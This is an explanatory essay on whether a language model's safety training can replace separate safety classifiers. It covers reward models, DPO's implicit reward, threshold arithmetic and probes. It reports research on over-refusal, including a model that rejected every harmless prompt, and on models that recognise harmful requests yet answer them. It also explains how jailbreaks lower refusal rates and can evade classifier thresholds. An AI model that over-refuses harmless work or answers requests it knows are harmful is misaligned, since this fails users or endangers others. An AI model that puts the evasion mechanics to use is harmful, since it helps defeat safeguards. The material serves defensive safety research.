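# Whether a model's own safety training can replace separate safety classifiers, and how classifier accuracy changes with model size

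## Reward models, refusal training and safety classifiers

A language model that talks to the public will get some requests it should turn down, such as for instructions to make a chemical weapon. Developers mainly handle these by training the model to decline and by running a safety classifier, a component that scores the conversation for harm and blocks it when the score is too high. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does both. The classifier costs money to run and sometimes blocks people who have done nothing wrong. It may also seem redundant, because a model that declines to explain nerve agents has presumably learned some ability to tell such requests from ordinary chemistry. Whether the training could replace the classifier is an open question, and it is hard to discuss without first distinguishing a few components that do similar-sounding jobs.

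One way to distinguish reward models, refusal training and safety classifiers is to follow two requests through each. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's public account of its own system, supplies a good pair: an acceptable request for a mustard recipe and an unacceptable request for a mustard gas recipe.

### Pretraining and the "base model"

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a network's weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model, which can be relied on only to continue text. Given the question about mustard gas, it may continue with an answer, a list of further questions, or a forum argument about who would ask such a thing. It may also produce a refusal if the text so far looks like a page where one would appear, but nobody has trained it to refuse. It treats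 the question about mustard the same way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The Qwen Team, whose *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of safety classifiers, got its examples of unsafe answers from base models because chat models with safety training rarely produced any.

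People who work on classifiers also use "base model" loosely, to mean the chat model that a classifier protects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's post, uses the term this way when giving running costs, as does a chart description in the post. That chat model has had all of its refusal training, so someone who says "the base model refuses anyway" almost certainly means the chat model. The remark would be false of a base model in the strict sense. "Base model" is best kept for the strict sense, and the chat model whose conversations a classifier screens is better called the "guarded model", a term the paper also uses.

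### From rankings to a reward

The best-known recipe for getting from a base model to a chat model is the one Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.

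A reward model is itself a language model, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains in its account of the method. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For every pair in which a person preferred y to y′, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a contractor looks at the mustard gas request and ranks a refusal above a recipe. If the reward model gives the refusal 2 and the recipe 0, the loss is about 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores past each other. Only the gap matters, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself.

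For the mustard request, the contractor ranks the recipe first. The reward model therefore has to score the same sentence, "I can't help with that", high after one prompt and low after the other. It can do this because its input includes both the prompt and the response.

In the next stage, reward training itself, the model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Refusal training is the part of reward training, or of the fine-tuning before it, that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

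The reward measures how much people would like a response, and harm is only one thing that affects it. A recipe with the wrong quantities and a rude refusal would both be bad responses to the mustard request and deserve low scores, but neither is dangerous. To use a reward model as a harm detector, someone would have to separate harm from accuracy, manners and everything else the contractors cared about, which are all combined in a single number.

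### Turning "refuse here, comply there" into a number

Human rankings are an imprecise way to teach a model which requests to refuse. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's first attempt to train on human safety rankings. The resulting model refused so readily that it achieved a perfect safety score but also rejected every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. The researchers traced the problem to the comparison data, which had too few examples of a refusal ranked low after a harmless prompt. In the running example, the reward model was trained on many comparisons that favored refusing questions about mustard gas, but hardly any that penalized refusing questions about mustard.

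Their alternative starts with a written content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which sets the kind of response each category should get. A request about mustard gas would call for a "hard refusal", meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, while a request about mustard would call for compliance. A soft refusal, used in conversations about self-harm, also has to acknowledge the user's emotional state. The researchers then break the desired behaviour into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "it apologises", "it refuses", "it is judgmental" or "it complies". Rules classify combinations of these as ideal, less good or unacceptable. When the policy calls for a hard refusal, a plain refusal is ideal, a refusal with a lecture is less good, and any compliance is unacceptable.

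To get numbers, a second language model acts as grader. It reads the prompt and the response and answers yes or no to each proposition, and the probability it puts on "yes" becomes a feature, φᵢ. Other features give the probability that the response falls into each class, such as "ideal". The reward is then

R_total = R_rm + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R_rm comes from a reward model that has learned only from helpfulness rankings, on data with no unsafe requests in it. The weights wᵢ come from synthetic comparisons, with four responses of known quality for each prompt. For any pair in which response a should beat response b, the fitting procedure lowers max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)), which reaches zero once a leads by at least one point.

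For example, suppose the helpfulness reward model gives any recipe a score of 3 and any refusal a score of 1. For the mustard gas request, the rules add 2 for refusing and subtract 3 for complying. The refusal then totals 3 and the recipe 0, so training makes the refusal more likely. For the mustard request, the rules for compliance apply, adding 2 for complying and subtracting 3 for refusing. Training now makes the recipe more likely, because it totals 5 and the refusal totals −2.

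In human evaluations of the finished models, 97.3% of the rule-trained model's responses were free of disallowed content, and it avoided refusing 97.0% of harmless prompts. The model trained on human safety data, which the researchers had repaired, scored 100% and 84.7%. The rule-trained model was therefore slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless prompts, though the test included only 70 prompts that called for a hard refusal. The method also depends heavily on the grader, whose accuracy in judging propositions ranged from 43.8% for the smallest model to 93.6% for the largest. Mu and colleagues used a moderation model, which is a safety classifier, to find safety-relevant prompts for the training.

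### What a safety classifier returns

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) published one of the early classifiers built from a language model. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on part of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. The classifier receives a list of harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's. It first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if unsafe, it lists the codes of the categories involved on a second line. For mustard gas that would be the category for illegal weapons, which covers chemical agents, while for mustard the output should just be "safe". The classifier's score is the probability of that first token.

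Later classifiers return more than a safe or unsafe label. Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", for content whose status depends on who is deploying the model, and for responses it also reports whether the guarded model refused. Like other classifiers, it had to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with similar wording. Its training data therefore included pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that it wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

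Classifiers differ in what they read as well as in what they return. An input classifier reads the prompt and can block the mustard gas request before the guarded model has written anything. An output classifier reads the response. The one that Sharma and colleagues built runs while the response is streaming to the user. After each token, it estimates whether the full response will turn out harmful, and it stops the stream if the estimate passes a set level. It can therefore cut off the guarded model partway through the recipe, but has nothing to stop if the model refuses.

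An output classifier that reads only the response can miss harm that is apparent only alongside the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with its prompt. This makes coded language easier to spot, because the classifier has also read the message that set up the code. A reward model also reads both the prompt and the response, so the exchange classifier is the fairest one to compare it with.

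A safety classifier does not have to be a separate language model. For example, a probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. It counts as a safety classifier because its score can be used to block a response.

### Training time and run time

The reward model and the classifier can be closely related, or even the same network. The Qwen Team used one version of Qwen3Guard to provide the reward for training a small chat model, and built another to filter live responses token by token. The training experiment shows why a harm score alone makes a poor reward. When the chat model was rewarded only for responses that the guard judged safe, its refusal rate on the test prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6% (with its step-by-step thinking mode off). Adding a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing brought the rate down to 5.3%, while one independent classifier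 still rated 98.1% of the responses safe. A second, stricter judge rated 86.5% safe.

Developers normally use a reward model only during training, so it doesn't process users' messages, whereas a safety classifier runs on live traffic and can stop a response. After training, the reward model affects the system only through the guarded model's weights. That effect includes an implicit reward, a score that can be calculated by comparing a response's probability before and after training.

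Training gives the guarded model a tendency to refuse to explain mustard gas, but at run time nothing checks whether its response would have earned a good score from the reward model. If someone finds wording under which that tendency fails, a guarded model without a classifier has no further defence. A developer who finds the classifier too cautious about mustard can change its threshold, but making the guarded model less cautious requires training it again or changing its instructions.

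When a system has both a safety-trained model and a separate classifier, either can cause a refusal, and published results often don't distinguish the two. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, make this criticism of the attack success rate, the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that obtain harmful content. A low rate may be due to the classifier or to the model it guards, and readers can't determine which from the rate for the whole system. Testers can easily separate the two by counting the classifier's blocks, since each block replaces the model's response with a fixed message.

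An attack success rate also depends on what the tester counts as success. In their trial with human attackers, Sharma and colleagues graded answers against a checklist of relevant facts and counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half the marks that a model without safety training would earn. Their main concern was universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that defeat the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. A system can be vulnerable to one even if its attack success rate is low. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, so a novice who extracts one answer by luck still lacks the rest and can't check the one they have. With a universal jailbreak, the novice can ask about the other steps and check the answers, because they in effect have a model with no safeguards.

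### Thresholds and rare harms

A developer can adjust the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a response or escalates it for a closer look. (In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and escalates suspicious cases to one that uses more.) Each threshold gives a true-positive rate, also called recall, which is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and cannot reduce either.

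Developers usually decide first how many false positives they will accept. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was a rise of half a percentage point in false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier to block 0.1% of WildChat.

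These limits look severe until one does the arithmetic. Take a million exchanges of which ten are harmful (an invented figure, but serious weapons requests must be rare), and a classifier with a 95% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It flags nine or ten of the harmful exchanges. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Improving the true-positive rate to a perfect 100% would add at most one more correct flag, while changes in the false-positive rate alter the picture completely:

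| False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 or 10 | about 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 9 or 10 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 or 10 | about 100 | 9% |

Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, is misleading here. A classifier that never flags anything would be 99.999% accurate, which is higher than the 99.9% of the classifier in the example.

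In the example, the production refusal rate, the share of real user traffic that the safeguard blocks, would be about 0.1%. That is almost the same as the false-positive rate because nearly all the traffic is harmless, but the two are different measures. Blocks can be counted directly, but as *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a description of one deployed safeguard, points out, working out how many were mistakes takes examples with known labels. Cunningham and colleagues report a production refusal rate of 0.05% for their final system. Anthropic reported that the earlier system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, measured on 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and the rise was not statistically significant.

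Researchers often prefer to compare classifiers by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) because it doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. It stays the same however rare harm is, so it can make a classifier look more reliable than it is when harm is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879. With the threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, and attacks making up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only about one alert in 250 would be true.

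The most useful measure of a safety classifier is its true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) argues for measuring at a false-positive rate of around 0.1%, because even 5% would spoil the service for too many ordinary users. The choice of metric can change which classifier looks better. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model as a safety classifier and had it reason in writing before giving a verdict. Averaged over nine test sets, it was 80.6% accurate and caught 76.9% of harmful cases, but it also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until the false-positive rate was at most 1%, it caught only 13.8% of harmful cases. Without the reasoning step, the classifier was less accurate but caught 40.0% at the same 1% limit.

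This is probably because reasoning pushes the scores to the extremes, so wrong verdicts are as confident as right ones and no threshold can separate them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the same pattern in another reasoning classifier, with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. This is a problem for any proposal to have the guarded model reason about a request and give its own verdict. Such a verdict might be right more often than a classifier's and still be a worse safeguard if the developer cannot reduce its false positives.

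## What reward training leaves in a model

People who think training could replace the classifier often say that a safety-trained model has internalised the safety signal, whether that signal came from human rankings or written rules. "Internalised" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the model refuses wherever the classifier would block, that someone could read a request's harmfulness from the model's activations even when the model answers it, or that the model correctly judges whether a request is harmful when asked.

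Only refusal replaces the classifier without another component, because if the model never writes the mustard gas recipe, there is nothing to block. Readable activations and correct verdicts stop nothing until another component acts on them, such as a probe with a threshold, or a second call to the model followed by a rule that blocks the response. Such a system doesn't need a separate classifier model, but it still contains a safety classifier.

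Reward training acts on what the model writes, including its refusals. For one common version, an exact formula gives how often the model would refuse if training worked perfectly.

### The best possible result of reward training

A developer who trains on reward alone risks pushing the model toward odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

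E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

As before, x is a prompt, y is a response and r(x, y) is the reward. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, usually a chat model that has had some fine-tuning but no reward training. E is the average over responses that the model in training writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as the two models' probabilities become more different. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

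For a single prompt, this means maximising the sum, over all possible responses, of

π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by −β gives a quantity to minimise, with log(π/π_ref) − r/β inside the brackets. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That divisor is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it doesn't add up to one. Its total is

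Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by Z(x) makes it a proper distribution. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x). Training can't change Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, the starting model and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is

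π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Ideal training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescales the results so the probabilities add up to one.

This formula was already known. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to give the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

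The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which anyone who has both models can compute. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes it for r in the loss that trains a reward model on pairs of responses, so the developer can train the chat model directly on human preferences without building a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues write that the network "represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward". This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that training leaves a usable classifier inside the model.

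### Why the implicit reward can't compare prompts

The other term, β log Z(x), is a problem for a safety classifier because it varies from prompt to prompt, while the classifier has to apply one threshold to every conversation. DPO can ignore the term because both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so it cancels.

Z(x) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every response the starting model could write. Rafailov and colleagues say that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. The estimate would also require the reward r(x, y), and a developer who had that wouldn't need to recover it from the model.

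Some of the missing information isn't in the trained model's response probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves the ideal trained model unchanged. For example, a reward model might give −10 to every possible response to one prompt, because the whole topic is vile, and +10 to every possible response to another. Training would leave the model's behaviour on both prompts unchanged, and the implicit reward would be zero for every response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise states in a lemma that the implicit reward recovers the original reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt.

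This matters even if the reward model is perfectly sensible. Suppose that each prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal and the mustard gas recipe, and that the reward model always puts the refusal 5β above the recipe. One user asks plainly, and the starting model already refuses 99.9% of the time. Another uses a jailbreak, and the starting model refuses only 1% of the time. The formula gives:

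| | Plain request | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal probability before training | 99.9% | 1% |
| Refusal probability after training | 99.9993% | 60% |
| Implicit reward of the refusal | 0.00β | 4.09β |
| Implicit reward of the recipe | −5.00β | −0.91β |
| Refusal minus recipe | 5.00β | 5.00β |

The recipe and its reward relative to refusing are the same in both cases, but its implicit reward is −5β after the plain request and about −0.9β after the jailbreak. A classifier that blocked anything below −2β would stop the recipe in the first case and let it through in the second. The implicit reward is therefore least negative where the starting model was most likely to write the recipe, which is a bad property for a safeguard.

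*GIFT* (2025), which combines DPO with other training methods, describes a related limit in training. Because the normalizing term Z(x) cannot feasibly be computed, DPO can learn only from pairs of responses, not from single labeled responses. Safety classifiers normally learn from single labeled responses, and they have to judge responses one at a time.

### Comparing a refusal with an answer

There is a good reply to this, which the last row of the table already suggests. Nobody has to use the implicit reward of one response. For any prompt, a developer can compute it for a refusal and for an answer, and subtract:

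r(x, refusal) − r(x, answer) = β log(π(refusal|x) / π_ref(refusal|x)) − β log(π(answer|x) / π_ref(answer|x))

Z(x) cancels because both responses follow the same prompt. The margin is 5β for both the plain request and the jailbreak, and it should be negative for the question about ordinary mustard. A developer can compare margins across prompts and set one threshold for all of them. The objection is therefore correct that reward training leaves something a classifier could use.

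The margin doesn't support the claim that the model's own refusals are enough. In the jailbreak column, the margin is as large as it is for the plain request, but the model still writes the recipe 40% of the time. To use the margin, a component has to compute it at runtime, compare it with a threshold and block the response.

This classifier would also be awkward to run. It needs both the starting model and the guarded model, which are the same size, and a particular refusal to compare with. The result may depend on how that refusal is worded. Most importantly, the reward mixes harm with everything else people care about, so the margin does too. If someone asks for next week's lottery numbers, "I can't know that" should beat a confident list of six numbers by a wide margin, even though the list would hurt no one.

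A variant that needs less compute doesn't use the starting model. *Toxicity Detection for Free* adds up the probabilities that the guarded model's response will begin with a word such as "Sorry" or "Cannot". For a toxic prompt, this total can be low enough that the model will usually answer, but still far higher than for a harmless prompt. The training has left a signal that a classifier can use, even though the model's own responses mostly don't reflect it.

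### From 1% to 60%, or to 99.6%

The 60% in the table deserves a closer look, because the argument over replacing the classifier depends a good deal on numbers like it. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the relation between a model's chance of success before and after ideal training. If refusing counts as success, p_ref is the chance of refusing before training, p is the chance afterwards and m is the reward margin, their result for ordinary reward training comes to

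log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p_ref / (1 − p_ref)) + m/β

A model that starts with a 1% probability of refusing has odds of 1 to 99. A margin of 5β multiplies those odds by e⁵, or about 148, so the model refuses about 60% of the time. A margin of 10β multiplies them by about 22,000, so the model refuses about 99.6% of the time. A classifier that blocks whenever the margin exceeds, say, 3β would block every attempt in both cases.

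Perfect training would stop at 60% refusal, even though the reward model prefers refusal every time, because that rate maximises the average reward minus the penalty. Going from 1% to 100% refusal would give an average reward of 5β and a penalty of β log 100, or 4.6β, leaving 0.4β. Refusing 60% of the time gives a reward of 3.0β and a penalty of 2.1β, leaving 0.9β. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the general point that, near the optimum of a penalised objective, making bad outputs rarer means giving up some of what the objective rewards.

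Even the ideal model never refuses 100% of the time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum keeps some probability on every response the starting model could give. At 99.6%, about one attempt in 220 still gets the recipe. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the recipe is for and how many attempts people can make.

The example favors the classifier by assuming that it measures the margin correctly despite the jailbreak. If the disguise lowers the measured margin to 1β, a classifier with a threshold of 3β blocks none of the disguised requests, while the model still refuses them slightly more often than before training. The threshold guarantees a block when the measured margin is high enough, but it doesn't make the measurement more accurate.

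Margins of 5β and 10β may also be too small. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derive the same relation with the reward replaced by the share of human raters who prefer one response. If 99 out of 100 raters prefer the refusal, the reward margin is log 99, or about 4.6. That is 4.6β when β = 1, close to 5β, but 46β when β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment, so 0.1 is not unusual. A margin of 46β would raise the model's refusal rate from 1% to almost 100%. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) likewise notes that an initially rare response can become frequent if its reward is high, even when the penalty is strong.

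According to the formula, a developer can get reliable refusals by lowering β, so refusal training need not leave a gap for a classifier to fill. The size of the gap depends on the starting probability, the margin and β, and an attacker can reopen it by finding a prompt with a low enough starting probability. At a margin of 10β, a jailbreak that cuts the starting probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the trained model's refusal rate from 99.6% to about 69%. The classifier's decision doesn't depend on the starting probability, as long as the jailbreak leaves the margin intact.

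### What real training does instead

The derivation assumes that training can produce any distribution over responses, that it reaches the optimum, that the starting model and β stay fixed throughout, and that the prompt is one the model trained on. Real training violates all of these assumptions to some extent, and the violations don't always shift the result in the same direction.

Some departures make refusal more reliable. Matrenok and colleagues note that some recent methods leave out the penalty. Without it, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing average reward drives a model towards a single outcome. On a mustard gas prompt, that outcome would ideally be refusal. Other developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the starting model with the latest version of the model in training. *Gradient Regularization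 Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that these resets work better than a fixed penalty. It adds that if every round reached its optimum, i rounds would produce the same model as a single round with β/i. In the example, two rounds with a margin of 5β would take refusal from 1% to 60% and then to 99.6%. Resets would also make the implicit reward harder to interpret, because comparing the model with its latest starting model would show only the last round's share of that reward.

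Other departures make refusal less reliable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that PPO, the algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, only approximates the optimum. Chen and colleagues measured how far finished models fall short. Using pairs of responses from a standard preference dataset, they counted how often a trained model gave the preferred response the higher probability. Under ideal training, the median figure over a range of β would have been between 93% and 99%, depending on the model. The four models they tested, including Meta's Llama 2 chat model, scored 40% to 42%. Part of the gap arises because preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities. With an adjustment for length, the models still scored only 53% or 54%, compared with ideal medians of 73% to 98%.

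Chen and colleagues also found that DPO rarely reversed the starting model's ranking of two responses, even when that model had given the worse one a higher probability. They used general preference data. Developers put much more effort into refusals than into the finer points of a summary, so the shortfall may be much smaller for refusals. Still, a jailbreak is a prompt after which the starting model ranks the wrong response first, and that is the kind of error DPO rarely corrected.

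*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the learning signal in ordinary safety training concentrates on the first few tokens, where a refusal begins, and barely changes the probabilities of later ones. The model learns to open with "I can't", and the rest of the refusal follows because text tends to continue as it began. If that is right, the model has learned much less about what a dangerous answer looks like halfway through. The implicit reward sums the changes in probability across tokens, so it would also be weak at that stage, where an output classifier monitoring a streaming response needs a good signal.

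The last assumption, that the prompt was in the training set, is probably the most important. The formula doesn't predict how the model will respond to a new jailbreak. That depends on how its training generalises, and the same is true of a separate classifier, so we can't tell from the mathematics which would do better.

### Implicit and explicit reward models compared

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this on equal terms. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, using the same preference pairs and the same loss. An explicit reward model computes its score by applying one added linear layer to the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. An implicit reward model uses the log-ratio from the DPO formula as its score. The researchers measured how often each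 kind gave the higher score to the better of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) cancels when both responses share a prompt, so any weakness of the implicit reward in this test is in addition to its inability to compare prompts.

In a small controlled test, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model were perfectly accurate on the original wording. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models almost always preferred disagreement in the paraphrased responses.

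They explain the difference by how a single training step affects other responses. In an explicit model, raising the score of one response also raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which tend to have similar meanings. In an implicit model, the effect also depends on whether the responses share tokens. Raising the probability of "Yes, I agree" can lower the probability of "Absolutely", because the two are alternative openings to the same answer. The implicit reward for a response can therefore fall even when training favors another response with the same meaning. The mathematical analysis holds the internal representations fixed, but the pattern remained in experiments that trained the whole network.

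The results on real preference data were less dramatic, and they don't all favour the explicit model. These are average accuracies for six models with between one and eight billion parameters:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
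| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Same subject, different test set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did clearly better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit models did as well or better, by almost ten points in one case. None of this was safety data, but a harmful answer in unfamiliar wording looks more like the first situation, and a kind of weapon missing from the training looks more like the second. Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by other researchers that, under similar simplifying conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the responses stay the same. Refusals vary little, so when a model compares a refusal with an answer, its implicit reward for the refusal may be more reliable than these figures suggest.

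A newer benchmark shows a similar result for safety, though the comparison is less clean. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow differing preferences. On its safety prompts, the implicit reward of an eight-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored 55.0%, while two recent explicit reward models of the same size scored 71.5% and 73.2%. The three models were trained on different data, so the gap can't all be attributed to how they compute the score.

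Implicit rewards are attractive for building classifiers that work token by token. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) explains that the log-ratio splits into a score for each part of a response, even if people have labelled only whole responses. But *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), citing earlier theoretical work, warns that such token-level scores can fit the training data and still generalise poorly, because it is hard to work out how much each token contributed to a single verdict on the whole response.

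Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on a puzzle about finding a route through a network that visits every point once. Its implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new puzzles, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet the model never produced a correct route. They prove that this can happen whenever correct responses start out improbable, because the log-ratio measures how much training changed a response's probability, not how probable the response became. Similarly, if refusals start out improbable, a model's implicit reward could always rank refusing above answering while the model almost always answers.

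## Reading a harm judgement from the model's activations

Language models often correctly classify a prompt as harmful when asked to, and then answer the same prompt when it comes from a user. This is close to the theoretical case of a model that ranks refusing above answering and still almost always answers.

### Recognising a harmful request and answering it anyway

In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) measured how often Mistral-7B responds unsafely and how well it identifies unsafe prompts. Mistral-7B is an open model with seven billion parameters. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of safe and unsafe requests, about half of which are jailbreaks. When the model received the test prompts as a user would send them, about half of its responses were unsafe.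 The researchers then put each prompt inside a short instruction to label it 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. The model labelled 84% of the unsafe prompts correctly and mislabelled only 2% of a set of ordinary exam questions. If the 84% and the unsafe response rate cover the same prompts, the model mislabelled only 16% of them, so it must have responded unsafely to at least a third of the prompts despite labelling them unsafe when asked.

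Llama Guard recognised only 56% of the same unsafe prompts, so asking the unprotected model worked better than running a dedicated classifier. The false-positive test was easy, though, because an exam question about history differs obviously from a request for mustard gas. A low error rate on such questions is weak evidence that the method would not wrongly flag a medical student who asks how mustard gas damages the skin.

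Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, ran a broader test on commercial models. Their benchmark has 990 plain prompts, split evenly between harmful, borderline and benign, and more than 5,000 jailbreak prompts. They asked each model to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. GPT-4 flagged about 87% of the harmful prompts, with or without a jailbreak, and 1.5% of the benign ones. All six general models scored better overall than the five specialised products. LLM Guard, one of those products, caught 80% of the jailbreaks but almost none of the plain harmful requests. The paper's summary table swaps the labels on these two figures, but its breakdown of plain requests shows LLM Guard at or near zero in every category. GPT-4 also produced the first draft of the benchmark's labels, which may have helped its score.

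Mariaccia and colleagues then compared each model's verdicts with its behaviour. The two conflicted on up to 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large. The researchers describe these as harmful prompts that the models recognised but answered anyway. Their chart also includes prompts that a model classified as benign but refused, so the share recognised as harmful and still answered may be lower. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) found the same conflict with jailbreaks, which the models in their study detected well but still often answered unsafely.

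The finding that general models outperform specialised ones has held up less well. In a follow-up benchmark, *BELLS-O* (2026), specialised classifiers matched the best general models at ordinary content moderation, but general models still did better on jailbreaks.

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. The request and a question about whether it is harmful are different prompts, and training can make the model likely to answer "yes" to the question without making it likely to refuse the request. A jailbreak is also written to get an answer, so it may lose much of its effect when the model is asked only to classify it. But asking the model to classify a request takes another call. A probe avoids this by using activations that the model has already computed while processing the request.

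### How a linear probe works

A language model computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token at every layer. They carry information about that token and those before it, and the next layer takes them as input. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these activations.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a simple recipe. Take a few hundred prompts that people have labelled safe or unsafe and run each through the model. At one chosen layer, record the activations for the last eight tokens of the prompt and average them, so that each prompt becomes a single list of numbers, h. Rescale each position in the list so that it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the training prompts. Then fit one weight per position, w, and an offset, b, in

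p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ is again the logistic function. Fitting lowers −log p for the harmful prompts and −log(1 − p) for the harmless ones. Only w and b change. The model's own weights stay as they were, so training a probe can't affect how the model responds to anyone.

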